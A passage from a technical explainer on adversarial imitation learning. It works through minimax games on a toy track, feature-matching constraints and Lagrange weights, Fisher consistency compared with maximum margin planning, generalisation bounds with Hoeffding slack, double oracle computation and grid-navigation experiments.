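The first part depends only on the learner, which does best in the middle, and the second depends only on the adversary, which does best at the ends. The value of the game is 1.

In the final case, the learner cannot stand in the middle, as if the track had a hole there that the demonstrator can step over. The expected 0–1 loss is then 1 − e wherever the learner stands, so the adversary always stands in the middle. The expected squared loss is 1 + 2e, so the adversary keeps to the ends.

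| Loss | Where the learner can stand | Learner's safest choice | Adversary's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Anywhere | Middle with probability 1/3 | Each position with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0–1 | Ends only | Either end | Always the middle | 1 |
| Squared | Anywhere | Always the middle | Each end with probability 1/2 | 1 |
| Squared | Ends only | Either end | Each end with probability 1/2 | 2 |

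With the 0–1 loss, the adversary behaves differently once the learner can no longer use the middle, even though the recordings are the same. A real demonstrator wouldn't move because someone else's robot became more limited. Chen and colleagues describe the adversary's policy as an estimate of the demonstrator's, but it is the possibility this particular learner most needs to guard against, rather than a best guess. It is therefore poorly suited to predicting where the demonstrator will stand.

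The extra loss in the "ends only" rows comes from the missing position, not from the method. Both ends are equally bad there, so the learner's choice between them makes no difference. A learner can also have an option that the adversary lacks. Fathony and colleagues let a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty, while the adversary must always name a label.

### Turning the constraint into weights

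We could solve the track by hand because the adversary had only one number to choose. With many time steps, the constraint is harder to handle because it applies to the average over all the adversary's behaviour. How often the adversary may climb the barrier in one run depends on what it does in the others. The standard remedy is to use *Lagrange multipliers*, which replace the constraint with weighted terms in the objective.

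The first step adds a term to the objective and lets the adversary use any policy at all:

min over π̂ of max over π̌ of min over w of E[ Σ loss(Ŝₜ, Šₜ) + w · (Σ φ(Šₜ) − c̃) ]

The vector w has one weight for each feature. If the adversary's feature averages match those of the demonstrations, the new term is zero for any weights. If one of the averages is too high, the minimisation over w can push the total towards minus infinity by making that feature's weight very negative, and if it is too low, by making the weight very positive. To keep the total large, the adversary therefore has to match the demonstrations' averages, so the problem is the same as before.

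The second step moves the choice of weights to the front:

min over w of min over π̂ of max over π̌ of E[ Σ loss(Ŝₜ, Šₜ) + w · Σ φ(Šₜ) ] − w · c̃

The weights are now chosen first, and once they are fixed, the players face an ordinary zero-sum game with no constraint on the averages. But swapping a min and a max can change the answer, as it did in the game at the wall before the players could randomise.

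The swap is safe here because the payoff is *bilinear*. Any stochastic policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose the learner draws its deterministic policy i with probability pᵢ, and the adversary draws policy j with probability qⱼ. The draws are independent, so the pair comes up with probability pᵢqⱼ, and the expected payoff is

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ ℓᵢⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼ ψⱼ

Here ℓᵢⱼ is the expected total loss when the learner follows policy i and the adversary follows policy j, and ψⱼ is w times the feature expectations of policy j. If we hold the learner's probabilities fixed, the payoff is a straight-line function of the adversary's, and the reverse is also true. (It wouldn't be a straight-line function of the probabilities of single actions, because those multiply along a trajectory.)

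With the learner's mixture fixed, the adversary is solving a linear programme, maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Replacing the constraints with Lagrange multipliers w leaves the optimum unchanged, as long as at least one policy satisfies the constraints. This justifies exchanging the order of optimisation over π̌ and w. With w fixed, the game has a finite table of payoffs, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of π̂ and π̌ doesn't matter either. Chen and colleagues place no further conditions on the loss, so it needn't be symmetric or smooth.

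Fathony and colleagues derive the equivalent result for classification in a different order. They exchange the two players first, then introduce the weights, and then exchange the weights with the adversary using Maurice Sion's 1958 generalisation of von Neumann's theorem. Their game then splits into a small game for each object, because one object's label doesn't affect another's. Policies don't split up like this, because an action affects which states can be reached later. The table therefore needs a row or column for every complete deterministic policy, and there are far too many to write down, so Chen and colleagues' algorithm has to work around this.

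### What the weights mean

The expression w · φ looks like the rewards of inverse reinforcement learning, and it does help to explain a player's behaviour. That player is the adversary. Given the learner's policy, the adversary plans as though its reward in state s at time t were

E[ loss(Ŝₜ, s) ] + w · φ(s)

The first part is the loss the adversary would inflict by being there, and the second is a term in w that keeps the adversary's averages in line with the demonstrations. The learner's best reply minimises only the expected loss, which has no term in w.

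On the track with a mean of 1, the weight is zero under both losses if the learner can stand anywhere, so the price is easier to see with a different mean. Suppose the demonstrator's mean position was 1.25, with the 0–1 loss and a learner that can stand anywhere. Grünwald and Dawid's solution covers this case. The learner avoids position 0, takes position 1 with probability 1/3 and takes position 2 with probability 2/3. The adversary uses positions 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. The value is 7/12 and the weight on position is 1/3. Adding 1/3 for each step along the track to the adversary's payoffs gives this table:

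| | Adversary at 0 | Adversary at 1 | Adversary at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner at 0** | 0 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| **Learner at 1** | 1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| **Learner at 2** | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

With the learner's mixture, every column averages 1, so the adversary does equally well at all three positions and can mix them in the proportions that give the required mean. Subtracting w · c̃ = 1/3 × 1.25 = 5/12 from 1 gives the game's value, 7/12. Without the weight, the adversary would always stand at 0, where the learner never goes, and its mean would be 0.

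The learner chooses between rows. The bonus is the same in every entry of a column, so it adds the same average amount, 5/12, to each row, and only the losses affect the comparison. The weights influence the learner indirectly, by changing what it has to defend against.

If the learner adopted the weight as its own reward, it would infer that the demonstrator liked being further along, and would always stand at 2. The adversary could then stand at 1 three-quarters of the time and at 2 otherwise, which keeps the mean at 1.25 and raises the learner's loss from 7/12 to 3/4.

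It would also be a mistake to read the weight as a fact about the demonstrator. These are the equilibrium weights for the same recorded mean of 1.25:

| | 0–1 loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner can stand anywhere** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Learner can stand only at the ends** | 1 | 2 |

The demonstrator is the same in every entry. The weight depends on how strongly the adversary would otherwise move away from the recorded mean, which depends on the loss and on where the learner can stand.

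The weight of zero under the squared loss would be useless as an inferred reward, but it does no harm here. When the learner stands in the middle, the adversary causes a loss of 1 by choosing either end. It can therefore reach a mean of 1.25 by choosing the far end more often, without reducing the loss, and no nonzero weight is needed to make it do so. The learner still has a clear best choice because it is trying to minimize the loss.

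The method separates rationalising the demonstrations from imitating them. The weights make the adversary's behaviour consistent with the recordings, and the loss determines how the learner should respond to that behaviour.

### The case against expecting the worst

The obvious objection is that demonstrators aren't malicious. A commuter has no interest in stranding a lorry, and a person teaching a robot usually wants it to succeed. People pursue their own goals rather than opposing the learner or acting at random, so the adversary may do things that no sensible person would.

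Chen and colleagues concede that the demonstrator's true policy is unlikely to be the one that harms the learner most. They argue that assuming the worst case avoids unwarranted guesses and also leads to guarantees about the learner's loss. These guarantees hold even if the demonstrator is a friendly teacher, because the learner's loss against any permitted policy is no greater than its loss against the worst one.

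This answers the objection that the model is unrealistic, but pessimism can still greatly increase the expected loss. In the track example with a mean of 1, the 0–1 loss and a learner that can stand anywhere, suppose we know from long experience that nine in ten demonstrators with this mean always stand in the middle, and the tenth alternates between the ends. A learner that trusts this experience stands in the middle and has an expected loss of 0.1. The cautious mixture loses 2/3 with either kind of demonstrator. If the experience is misleading and all the new demonstrators alternate, the trusting learner loses 1. Whether protection against that outcome is worth the higher expected loss depends on how far one trusts one's prior knowledge. Ziebart calls pessimism "safer/better in general". It is safer in the sense that its worst-case loss is smaller, but it doesn't follow that it is better.

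Grünwald and Dawid, whose mathematics the method builds on, neither recommend nor criticise the approach, but they warn that all minimax methods have problems. They add that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, and that their generalisation has the same problem.

The constraint set may be any convex set, so the designer can add some prior knowledge to the game. If the designer is sure that the demonstrator stands in the middle at least 80% of the time, they can add this as a constraint on the adversary. The learner's safest choice is then to stand in the middle all the time, and the value of the game falls from 2/3 to 0.2. But if the designer is wrong, the real demonstrator lies outside the set and the learner can lose more than 0.2.

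How much worse the learner does by assuming the worst also depends on whether the features suit the loss. Under the squared loss, the cautious learner stands in the middle, which is also the best place to stand if the demonstrator never leaves it. Caution does no harm here because the learner's best choice depends only on the demonstrator's mean position, which is known from the recordings. Under the 0–1 loss, the best choice depends on how often the demonstrator stands at each position, and the mean doesn't determine this. If the designer measures those frequencies instead, the adversary must match them exactly, and the learner goes where the demonstrator stood most often. For a demonstrator who always stood in the middle, this lowers the value of the game from 2/3 to zero.

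## What consistency and the generalisation bound guarantee

If the designer measures the wrong features, more recordings may not help the learner. On the track with positions 0, 1 and 2, suppose the demonstrator stands at position 1 75% of the time and at position 2 25% of the time. A learner that knew this would always stand at position 1, for an expected 0–1 loss of 0.25. But if the designer measures only the mean position, 1.25, the learner uses the cautious mixture worked out earlier. Its expected loss is then 7/12, or about 0.58, however many recordings there are.

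Chen and colleagues prove that the learner finds the best policy if the features are good enough, and they prove an upper bound on its loss when the features aren't.

### Fisher consistency

Suppose an imitation method knows the demonstrator's policy π exactly and has features expressive enough to describe it. Chen and colleagues call the method *Fisher consistent* if the policy it then produces always satisfies

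π_imit ∈ argmin over π̂ of E[ loss(π, π̂) ]

where "argmin" means the set of policies with the smallest expected loss. This has to hold for any dynamics of the demonstrator and the learner, so the definition covers differences in embodiment. It compares the learner only with other policies its own body could carry out. A lorry that can't cross the bridge may be following its best policy and still end up far from the commuter.

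The first theorem says that the adversarial game is Fisher consistent for every loss that adds up over states. With rich enough features, π is the only policy that matches the demonstrations. The adversary then has no choice to make and the maximum disappears:

min over π̂ of max over π̌ in {π} of E[ Σ loss(Ŝₜ, Šₜ) ] = min over π̂ of E[ Σ loss(Ŝₜ, Sₜ) ]

The right-hand side is the smallest expected loss against the real demonstrator, as the definition requires. The proof is short because the "rich enough" condition already contains most of the result.

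Taken literally, the condition is usually impossible to meet. Two policies that differ only in states the demonstrator never reaches have the same feature totals, so no choice of features can distinguish them. This doesn't matter because the expected loss depends only on how likely the demonstrator is to be in each state at each time step, so the features only need to determine those probabilities. One way is to use a separate indicator for every combination of state and time step, equal to 1 when the demonstrator is in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. A 9 by 9 grid with 16 time steps would have 1,296 indicators. Chen and colleagues used seven features in their tests on a grid of this size, so we can't use the theorem to predict how well the method should do there.

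Detailed features need a lot of data because the designer has to estimate how often each one occurs. They may also help little in a new situation. An indicator for being on the town's main street at minute 12 helps to determine the commuter's route while the bridge is shut, but not what the commuter will do when it reopens. Journey time is more helpful for predicting that, if the commuter cares about time, but it doesn't determine the exact route because many routes take equally long.

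### Why a margin can miss the best choice

Chen and colleagues point out that maximum margin planning isn't consistent even for the *Hamming loss*, which counts the time steps at which the learner and demonstrator are in different states. The inconsistency arises even with a single time step.

Suppose the demonstrator chooses among three routes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the learner loses 1 for taking a different route. The learner's best policy is always to take the first route, for an expected loss of 0.6. With only one choice to make, maximum margin planning reduces to a classifier that Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer developed in the early 2000s. It gives each route j a score fⱼ and picks the route with the highest score. When the demonstrator takes route y, the training cost is

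max over j ≠ y of (1 + fⱼ − f_y), or zero if this is negative

If all the scores are equal, every recording costs 1. If the first route's score is 1 higher than the others, recordings of that route cost nothing, but each of the others costs 2, so the average is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. For any lead m between 0 and 1, the average is

0.4(1 − m) + 0.6(1 + m) = 1 + 0.2m

The cheapest lead is therefore zero. The three routes tie, and the method never singles out the best one, however many recordings it has.

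If the best route has probability p, the average becomes 1 + (1 − 2p)m, so a lead reduces the average only when p is above 1/2. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) established this condition and proposed repairs for several classifiers that are not consistent. With two options, the condition always holds except in exact ties, but it is hard to meet for long routes. A demonstrator who makes the usual choice with probability 0.9 at each of ten junctions follows the usual route only 35% of the time. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) notes that the condition is much harder to meet when the number of possible outputs is exponentially large.

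Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, found the same problem in an experiment. They divided a circle into three sectors, and in each sector gave one label a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each. They trained nine classifiers on 500 points, and the Crammer–Singer classifier did no better than guessing, however strongly they penalised large scores. They also proved that no rule for adjusting this penalty to the amount of data can make the classifier reliable in general.

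Glasmachers had earlier published a proof of the opposite in *Universal Consistency of Multi-Class Support Vector Classification*. The two results can't both be right. The later paper's counterexample has a single input and three classes, none with a probability above 1/2, and uses the calculation above. Equal scores minimise the training loss, and scores of zero also minimise the penalty, so scores of zero are optimal however the two are weighted.

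The circle experiments also show that Fisher consistency is a poor guide to performance when features are scarce. Only one of the nine classifiers did well both with and without noise, and its training loss, which adds up the margin shortfalls instead of taking the largest, is not Fisher consistent. Another classifier has a consistent loss but did badly in both cases, because with so few features even the best decision rule couldn't meet the margins that classifier required.

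Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) proved in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that, with more than two options, maximum margin methods are consistent only if the loss is a distance and, for any three options, a single option z lies "between" each pair. This means that going from one option to another through z adds nothing to the distance. The 0–1 loss doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does the squared loss, which isn't a distance. Straight-line distance on a grid also fails, because no cell can lie on all three lines between three cells that aren't in a row.

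Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that maximum margin methods are consistent when the loss is the absolute distance along a track, or any other distance measured along the branches of a tree. For other distances, they show that these methods still choose the best option if one option has a probability of at least 1/2.

### The same three routes in the adversarial game

In the adversarial game, a route's score is the bonus the adversary gets for picking it, as set by the weights. The training cost is the value of the game minus the average score of the demonstrator's routes.

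When all three routes score 0, the adversary picks each a third of the time and the game's value is 2/3. Suppose the first route scores 1 instead. If the learner always takes it, the adversary gets 1 whichever route it picks, from the score if it picks the first route and from the learner's loss if it picks another. The game's value is then 1. The demonstrator's average score is 0.4, so the training loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

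| Scores | Crammer–Singer cost | Adversarial cost |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 2/3 |
| First route 1 ahead | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The adversarial cost is lower when the first route is ahead. In both rows it also equals the learner's real expected loss, which is 2/3 for guessing at random and 0.6 for always taking the first route.

Fathony and colleagues proved consistency results for classification in general. Suppose a wrong label always has a higher loss than the right one, and exactly one label has the smallest expected loss. The adversarial method then gives that label the highest score, provided it uses the true distribution and the scores are unrestricted. If several labels tie for the smallest expected loss, some optimal sets of scores rank one of them highest, but others may not unless the loss meets a further condition.

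They also proved a version closer to the embodiment problem. If the learner uses its own strategy from the game instead of picking the option with the highest score, the method is consistent for any table of losses, even if the learner's options differ from the adversary's. This holds because, at the best scores, the true distribution is one of the adversary's optimal strategies. The learner's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to it, so it has the smallest possible expected loss under the true distribution.

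All these theorems assume perfect training. *Calibration inequalities* cover imperfect training by limiting how far the real loss can be above its minimum when the training loss is still slightly above its own. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, derive one for two-class decisions that weigh accuracy against fairness between groups. Chen and colleagues don't derive one for policies, but their second theorem limits the learner's loss when the features are imperfect.

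### The generalisation bound

Suppose the constraint set Ξ contains the demonstrator's true policy with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem then says

P( expected loss against the real demonstrator > value of the game ) ≤ α

The probability refers to which demonstrations the designer collects. If the true policy is in the set, the adversary could have chosen it, so its actual choice must be at least as bad for the learner as the true policy. The bound applies to the average over many runs, and any single run may be worse.

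The designer knows the value of the game once training ends, before the learner encounters the real demonstrator. A low training loss is usually weak evidence of good performance on new data unless the designer also limits how flexible the learner is. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, explain that the bound for worst-case methods holds without such a limit.

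A short argument connects this bound to consistency. Let "best" be the policy with the smallest loss against the real demonstrator. If the set contains the true policy, then

real loss of the learner's policy ≤ its worst-case loss ≤ worst-case loss of the best policy

The second inequality holds because the learner chose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The learner's loss therefore exceeds the best policy's by at most the amount the adversary can add to the best policy's loss. That amount goes to zero as the adversary's set shrinks towards the true policy. When the set contains only the true policy, the learner does as well as the best policy, which is Fisher consistency.

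A set based on exact averages will rarely contain the true policy. Suppose the demonstrator at the barrier climbs over with a true probability of 75%. In 100 recordings, the chance of seeing exactly 75 climbs is about 9%. With any other count, exact matching excludes the true policy. With 10,000 recordings, the observed average is likely to be closer to 75%, but the chance of an exact match falls to about 0.9%.

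The theorem is still correct, because Chen and colleagues state it for cases where the designer can define a set that includes the true policy. But the exact matching they use as their main example seldom meets this condition. Mazuelas and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier adversarial classifiers. Those methods assume that inputs occur exactly as often as in the training data, so the set excludes the true distribution and the bound on future errors no longer holds. Fathony and colleagues' bound has the same limitation, since it covers new labels for the training inputs but not new inputs.

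### How much slack the constraints need

The usual remedy is to let each of the adversary's feature averages differ from the recorded one by up to some slack λ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe amount. If a feature total lies in a range of width 1 and we average it over n independent demonstrations, the chance that the average is wrong by λ or more is at most 2 exp(−2nλ²). For m features, the chance that at least one is wrong by that much is at most m times as large. Setting this equal to α gives

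λ = √( ln(2m/α) / 2n )

The standard version of Chen and colleagues' grid test has 7 features and 100 training demonstrations. With α = 0.05, the slack is √(ln 280 / 200) ≈ 0.168 times each feature's range. That range is for the feature's total over a whole trajectory, so a feature between 0 and 1 at each of 16 time steps has a range of 16 and a slack of about 2.7. We can't reduce the slack by counting each time step as a separate observation, because the steps of one trajectory depend on each other.

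Halving the slack takes four times as many demonstrations. Adding features raises the number needed much less, because m appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 demonstrations, 70 features need a slack of 20% and the 1,296 indicators need 23%. But the demonstrator is in one of 81 cells at any time, so the average frequency of an indicator is only 1.2%, and a slack of 23 percentage points barely constrains the adversary in any one cell. Detailed features therefore become useful only with many more demonstrations.

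The demonstrator on the track shows both effects. Suppose the recordings have exactly the true frequencies, 75% in the middle and 25% at position 2. With 95% confidence, the method can guarantee these expected 0–1 losses:

| What the designer measures | 100 recordings | 400 recordings | Unlimited recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Frequency of each position | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

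With 100 recordings, the mean needs a slack of 0.27, so the adversary can move it from 1.25 down to 1 and use all three positions equally often. The learner can then guarantee a loss of only 0.67, which it could also guarantee by guessing at random without any recordings. Measuring the three frequencies requires slightly more slack relative to their range, but the guarantee is much better because this loss depends directly on the frequencies. Only the bottom row reaches the best possible loss of 0.25.

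Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it uses only a feature's range. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026), a paper on classification, uses the same logarithmic term but multiplies it by each feature's standard deviation in the training data, which gives less slack to features that vary little. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) also scales by the standard deviation but treats the multiplier as an adjustable setting. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the slack by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. This may produce a better classifier, but the designer no longer knows the probability that the set contains the truth, on which the bound depends.

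Mazuelas and colleagues also prove that, with suitably rich features, their classifiers' error rate approaches the lowest possible as the data grow. They give a weaker bound for when the uncertainty set does not contain the true distribution. Chen and colleagues prove neither result for policies, where one would also have to decide how quickly to add features as the number of demonstrations grows.

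### The best policy may not look like the demonstrator

Suppose the demonstrator goes to −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the learner knows this exactly. Under the squared loss, a learner that always stands at 0 is one step away, for a loss of 1. A learner that independently picks −1 or +1 with the same odds is in the same place as the demonstrator half the time and two steps away the other half, for an average loss of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. A Fisher consistent method must therefore put the learner at 0, where the demonstrator never goes.

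Other losses lead to different answers:

| Loss | Always at 0 | Always at +1 | Copy the 50–50 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log loss | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |

As with the commuter's 60–40 split, only the log loss makes copying the demonstrator's proportions the single best option. *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) states this property for classifiers in general. Consistency alone does not ensure that a learner reproduces the demonstrator's variety, so a designer who wants that has to choose a loss that rewards it.

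Whether standing at 0 is sensible depends on the task. Waiting in the middle is a good plan for a robot carrying tools for someone who might turn either way, but not if the demonstrator was avoiding a tree at 0. In that case, the designer would have to include the tree in the learner's dynamics or add a loss for hitting it. Both theorems take the loss and the dynamics as given, so neither can be used to check whether the designer has left the tree out. They also don't guarantee how much reward the learner earns under the demonstrator's own reward function.

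Even a loss that never favours the middle can fail to measure how one position follows another. Suppose the demonstrator picks a side of a corridor at random and stays on it for ten steps. With the 0–1 loss at each step, a learner that picks one side and stays there has an expected loss of 5. A learner that crosses over at every step, if its dynamics allow it, has the same expected loss, because each step is scored separately and the demonstrator is equally likely to be on either side. To penalise the crossing, the designer can add the previous position to the state and include a loss for changing sides when the demonstrator doesn't.

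## Computing the equilibrium, and the tests on grid navigation and camera control

The one-step game on the track had a payoff table with nine entries. The standard test problem that Chen and colleagues used is a 9 by 9 grid with 16 time steps. A deterministic policy specifies one of four moves for each of the 81 cells at each step, which makes 1,296 choices and 4¹²⁹⁶ possible policies, a number with 781 digits. The payoff table has that many rows and columns, so no computer could store it.

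There is always an equilibrium in which each player uses very few of these policies, at most 1,297, but finding them is difficult. The loss and the features depend on a policy only through the 1,296 probabilities of being in each cell at each step. By Carathéodory's theorem in geometry, a mixture of at most 1,297 deterministic policies can reproduce any set of these probabilities that a stochastic policy can produce.

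### Growing a small game

Chen and colleagues use the *double oracle* method, which comes from a problem about avoiding surveillance. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), considered a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent decides where to hide sensors. An "oracle" is just a routine that finds one player's *best response*, meaning its best single policy against a fixed strategy of the other player. In Chen and colleagues' version, the steps are:

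1. Start with a few policies for each player and solve the small game between them.
2. Find the adversary's best response to the learner's strategy, searching all the adversary's policies. If it raises the payoff above the value of the small game, add it as a column.
3. Solve the enlarged game and find the learner's best response to the adversary's strategy. If it lowers the payoff, add it as a row.
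4. Repeat until neither best response is an improvement.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by switching policies, even to one outside the small table, so the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. One can also stop early with a known bound on the error. The adversary's best response gives the learner's largest possible loss under its current strategy, and the learner's best response gives its smallest possible loss against the adversary's current strategy. The value of the full game lies between these two losses.

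On the track with a mean of 1.25 and a weight of 1/3, suppose both players start at position 1, where the payoff is 1/3. The adversary's best response is to move to position 2, which raises the payoff to 5/3 and adds a second column. The learner's best response is to move there too, which lowers the payoff to 2/3 and adds a second row. In the equilibrium of this 2 by 2 game, the learner stands at position 1 a third of the time and at position 2 the rest, and the value is 1. The payoff would stay at 1 if the adversary moved to position 0 and rise to 1.5 if the learner did, so neither player gains by adding that position. The method then stops, and the learner's strategy is the same as the one computed from the full table.

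McMahan and colleagues tested the method on maps of up to 269 by 226 cells, and it needed between 14 and 47 rounds on the problems they tabulated. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the method took 18 seconds. A general-purpose solver given the whole problem at once took almost two and a half hours, partly because it was running out of memory. However, their opponent had at most 328 options, whereas the adversary in the imitation game chooses among complete policies.

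### Finding a best response by planning

Although there are 4¹²⁹⁶ policies, finding a best response is an ordinary planning problem. Once the learner's strategy is fixed, we can calculate the probability that the learner is in each state at each time. These probabilities give the expected loss in state s at time t. Adding w · φ(s) gives rewardₜ(s), the reward the adversary plans with.

Suppose that at some step the learner is at position 0 on the track with probability 0.7 and at position 2 with probability 0.3, and that the loss is the distance between the players. The expected loss is 0.6 if the adversary is at position 0, 1 if it is at position 1, and 1.4 if it is at position 2. With a weight of −0.5 on position, the adversary's rewards become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so position 2 changes from its best position to its worst. The learner's probabilities change over time, so the rewards do too,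 and the adversary's best action at a given position may depend on the time step.

*Value iteration* solves this problem by working backwards from the last step. The value of a state at the last step is its reward. At each earlier step, the value is

Vₜ(s) = rewardₜ(s) + max over a of Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The learner's best response comes from the same calculation with its own dynamics τ̂, a minimum in place of the maximum, and the expected loss alone in place of the reward. The calculation therefore handles different bodies without any extra machinery.

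Chen and colleagues say that value iteration takes O(|S||A|T) time, which is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. For the standard grid, that means computing 81 × 4 × 16 = 5,184 action values. They assume that calculating the expected losses takes little time by comparison, which isn't always true. On a slippery floor, the learner might be in many different cells, and averaging the loss over all of them for every possible position of the adversary can take up to 81 × 81 × 16 = 104,976 multiplications. A computer can still do this quickly, but the method has to repeat it for both players in every round, and again each time the weights change.

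### Adjusting the weights

For most weights, the adversary's equilibrium strategy doesn't match the demonstrations. An outer loop starts with all weights at zero, solves the game, and then changes the weights:

w ← w − η ( E[ Σ φ(Šₜ) ] − c̃ )

Here η is the step size, which the designer chooses for each update. If the adversary's average for a feature is higher than the average in the demonstrations, that feature's weight falls and the adversary gains less by seeking it out. The loop ends when the weights stop changing.

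On the track, a weight of zero makes the adversary use all three positions equally often, so its mean is 1, which is 0.25 below the recorded mean of 1.25. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the weight goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375, 0.292, 0.354 and 0.304, approaching the correct value of 1/3 from both sides. It overshoots because the adversary's mean jumps from 1 to 1.5 as the weight rises past 1/3. The step sizes have to shrink, or the weight would keep jumping back and forth. At exactly 1/3, several strategies tie, and only one of them has the recorded mean. The double oracle run above had the right weight and still ended with an adversary whose mean was 1.5.

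The learner's strategy, by contrast, is already close to the exact answer at a weight of 0.304. The learner stands at positions 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, and the exact values are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. A bad start also can't make the loop settle on the wrong weights. For any fixed strategy of the adversary, the objective is a linear function of w, and the game takes the maximum of these functions. That maximum is a convex function with kinks, so any minimum the loop reaches is global.

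Chen and colleagues see a computational advantage over maximum causal entropy, which has to sum over all policies. Their method needs only a planner, and it mixes only policies that compete with the demonstrated behaviour under the current weights. It also avoids the distortion that an unused loop can cause in the entropy method's normaliser. But with finitely many states and a fixed horizon, a recursion much like value iteration can compute the entropy method's sum, so the saving in computation is smaller than this comparison suggests.

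### Where the method stops scaling

The method needs a finite list of states, a loss that adds up over time steps, and the dynamics of both demonstrator and learner. The first obstacle is often the number of states. Chen and colleagues use 305 states to describe a camera that turns left and right. A robot arm with seven joints, each described at the same resolution, would have 305⁷ states, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Later adversarial methods handle such problems by replacing exact planning with neural networks.

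The number of rounds is harder to predict. McMahan and colleagues warned that if the method ends up adding every row and column, it is slower than solving the whole game directly. Zhang and Sandholm, in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), say that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, but they also construct games that take impractically many. In one of them, each player picks a number, and the player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number available. But if the highest number in the small game is 5, neither player's best response is above 6, so the highest number rises by at most one per round. If the players write their numbers as 30 binary digits, there are over a billion numbers to go through, even though the equilibrium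 uses only one policy per player.

In that game, what happens next depends on both players' moves together. Chen and colleagues rule this out, so the result shows only that a small equilibrium can exist and still be slow to find, not that this can happen in their game.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) avoids the problem by having each player choose the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step, instead of mixing complete policies. For these probabilities to be consistent over time, the total probability of arriving in a state must equal the total probability of the actions the player then takes there. On the standard grid, each player chooses 5,184 probabilities. The expected loss is still linear in either player's probabilities when the other's are fixed, so the game remains convex.

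They also add a penalty on large weights. The adversary may then deviate from the recorded averages, but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation. The method can therefore still be used when no policy matches the averages exactly, a case in which the 2016 version has no solution.

Bashiri and colleagues timed both methods on grid problems like those of 2016. The two methods reached almost the same objective values, so the comparison is mostly about speed:

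| Problem size | Double oracle | Bashiri and colleagues' method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 30 s | 1.6 s | 19 times |
| 1,024 | 141 s | 6.0 s | 24 times |
| 2,000 | 608 s | 99 s | 6 times |
| 5,500 | 4,970 s | 881 s | 6 times |

The sizes appear to count combinations of cell and time step, since they fit square grids from 4 by 4 to 14 by 14 with horizons of twice the width. If so, double oracle took 83 minutes on a 14 by 14 grid. The newer method is much faster at every size, but its running time grew more quickly than double oracle's over this range. The exponential slowdown that Bashiri and colleagues warn of is a worst case and did not occur in these tests.

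### Navigation on a grid

In Chen and colleagues' grid experiments, a simulated robot travels from a random cell to a random target. Each cell's cost is a weighted sum of its seven features plus random noise. The demonstrator knows the full cost, including the noise, and follows the best policy for it. The learner's features leave out the noise, so no reward it can express will explain every route perfectly. In the standard version, a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the robot to a different neighbouring cell.

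They generated 200 trajectories, trained on half of them and tested on the rest. The loss at each step was the straight-line distance between learner and demonstrator, divided by the largest possible loss. They compared their method only with maximum margin planning, which used the same distance to set its margins. They then varied the conditions one at a time:

| Condition | Range tested | Standard value |
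|---|---|---|
| Probability that a move succeeds | 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Weight of the cost noise | 0 to 5 | 1 |
| Width of the grid | 5 to 15 cells | 9 cells |
| Number of trajectories | 50 to 300 | 200 |

The adversarial method had the lower loss in every setting. Chen and colleagues published the results without a table of numbers, as plots with 95% confidence intervals and axes that run from 2 to 7 at most. On the standard grid, a total loss of 3 over 16 steps means the robots were about two cells apart on average, if the normaliser is the corner-to-corner distance.

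The amount of data made little difference. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that methods which estimate the demonstrator's costs learn efficiently. It could also mean that seven features capture too little about a route for more recordings to help much, however good the method is.

The adversarial method's consistent advantage over maximum margin planning is less surprising than it looks, because maximum margin planning does poorly when demonstrations vary in ways no reward can explain, and every setting contained some variation of this kind. With no cost noise, moves still failed 30% of the time, so a single recording could include an unusual number of failures, and the costs were still noisy when every move succeeded. No test removed both sources of variation at once, so the results don't show whether the adversarial method also has an advantage on clean demonstrations.

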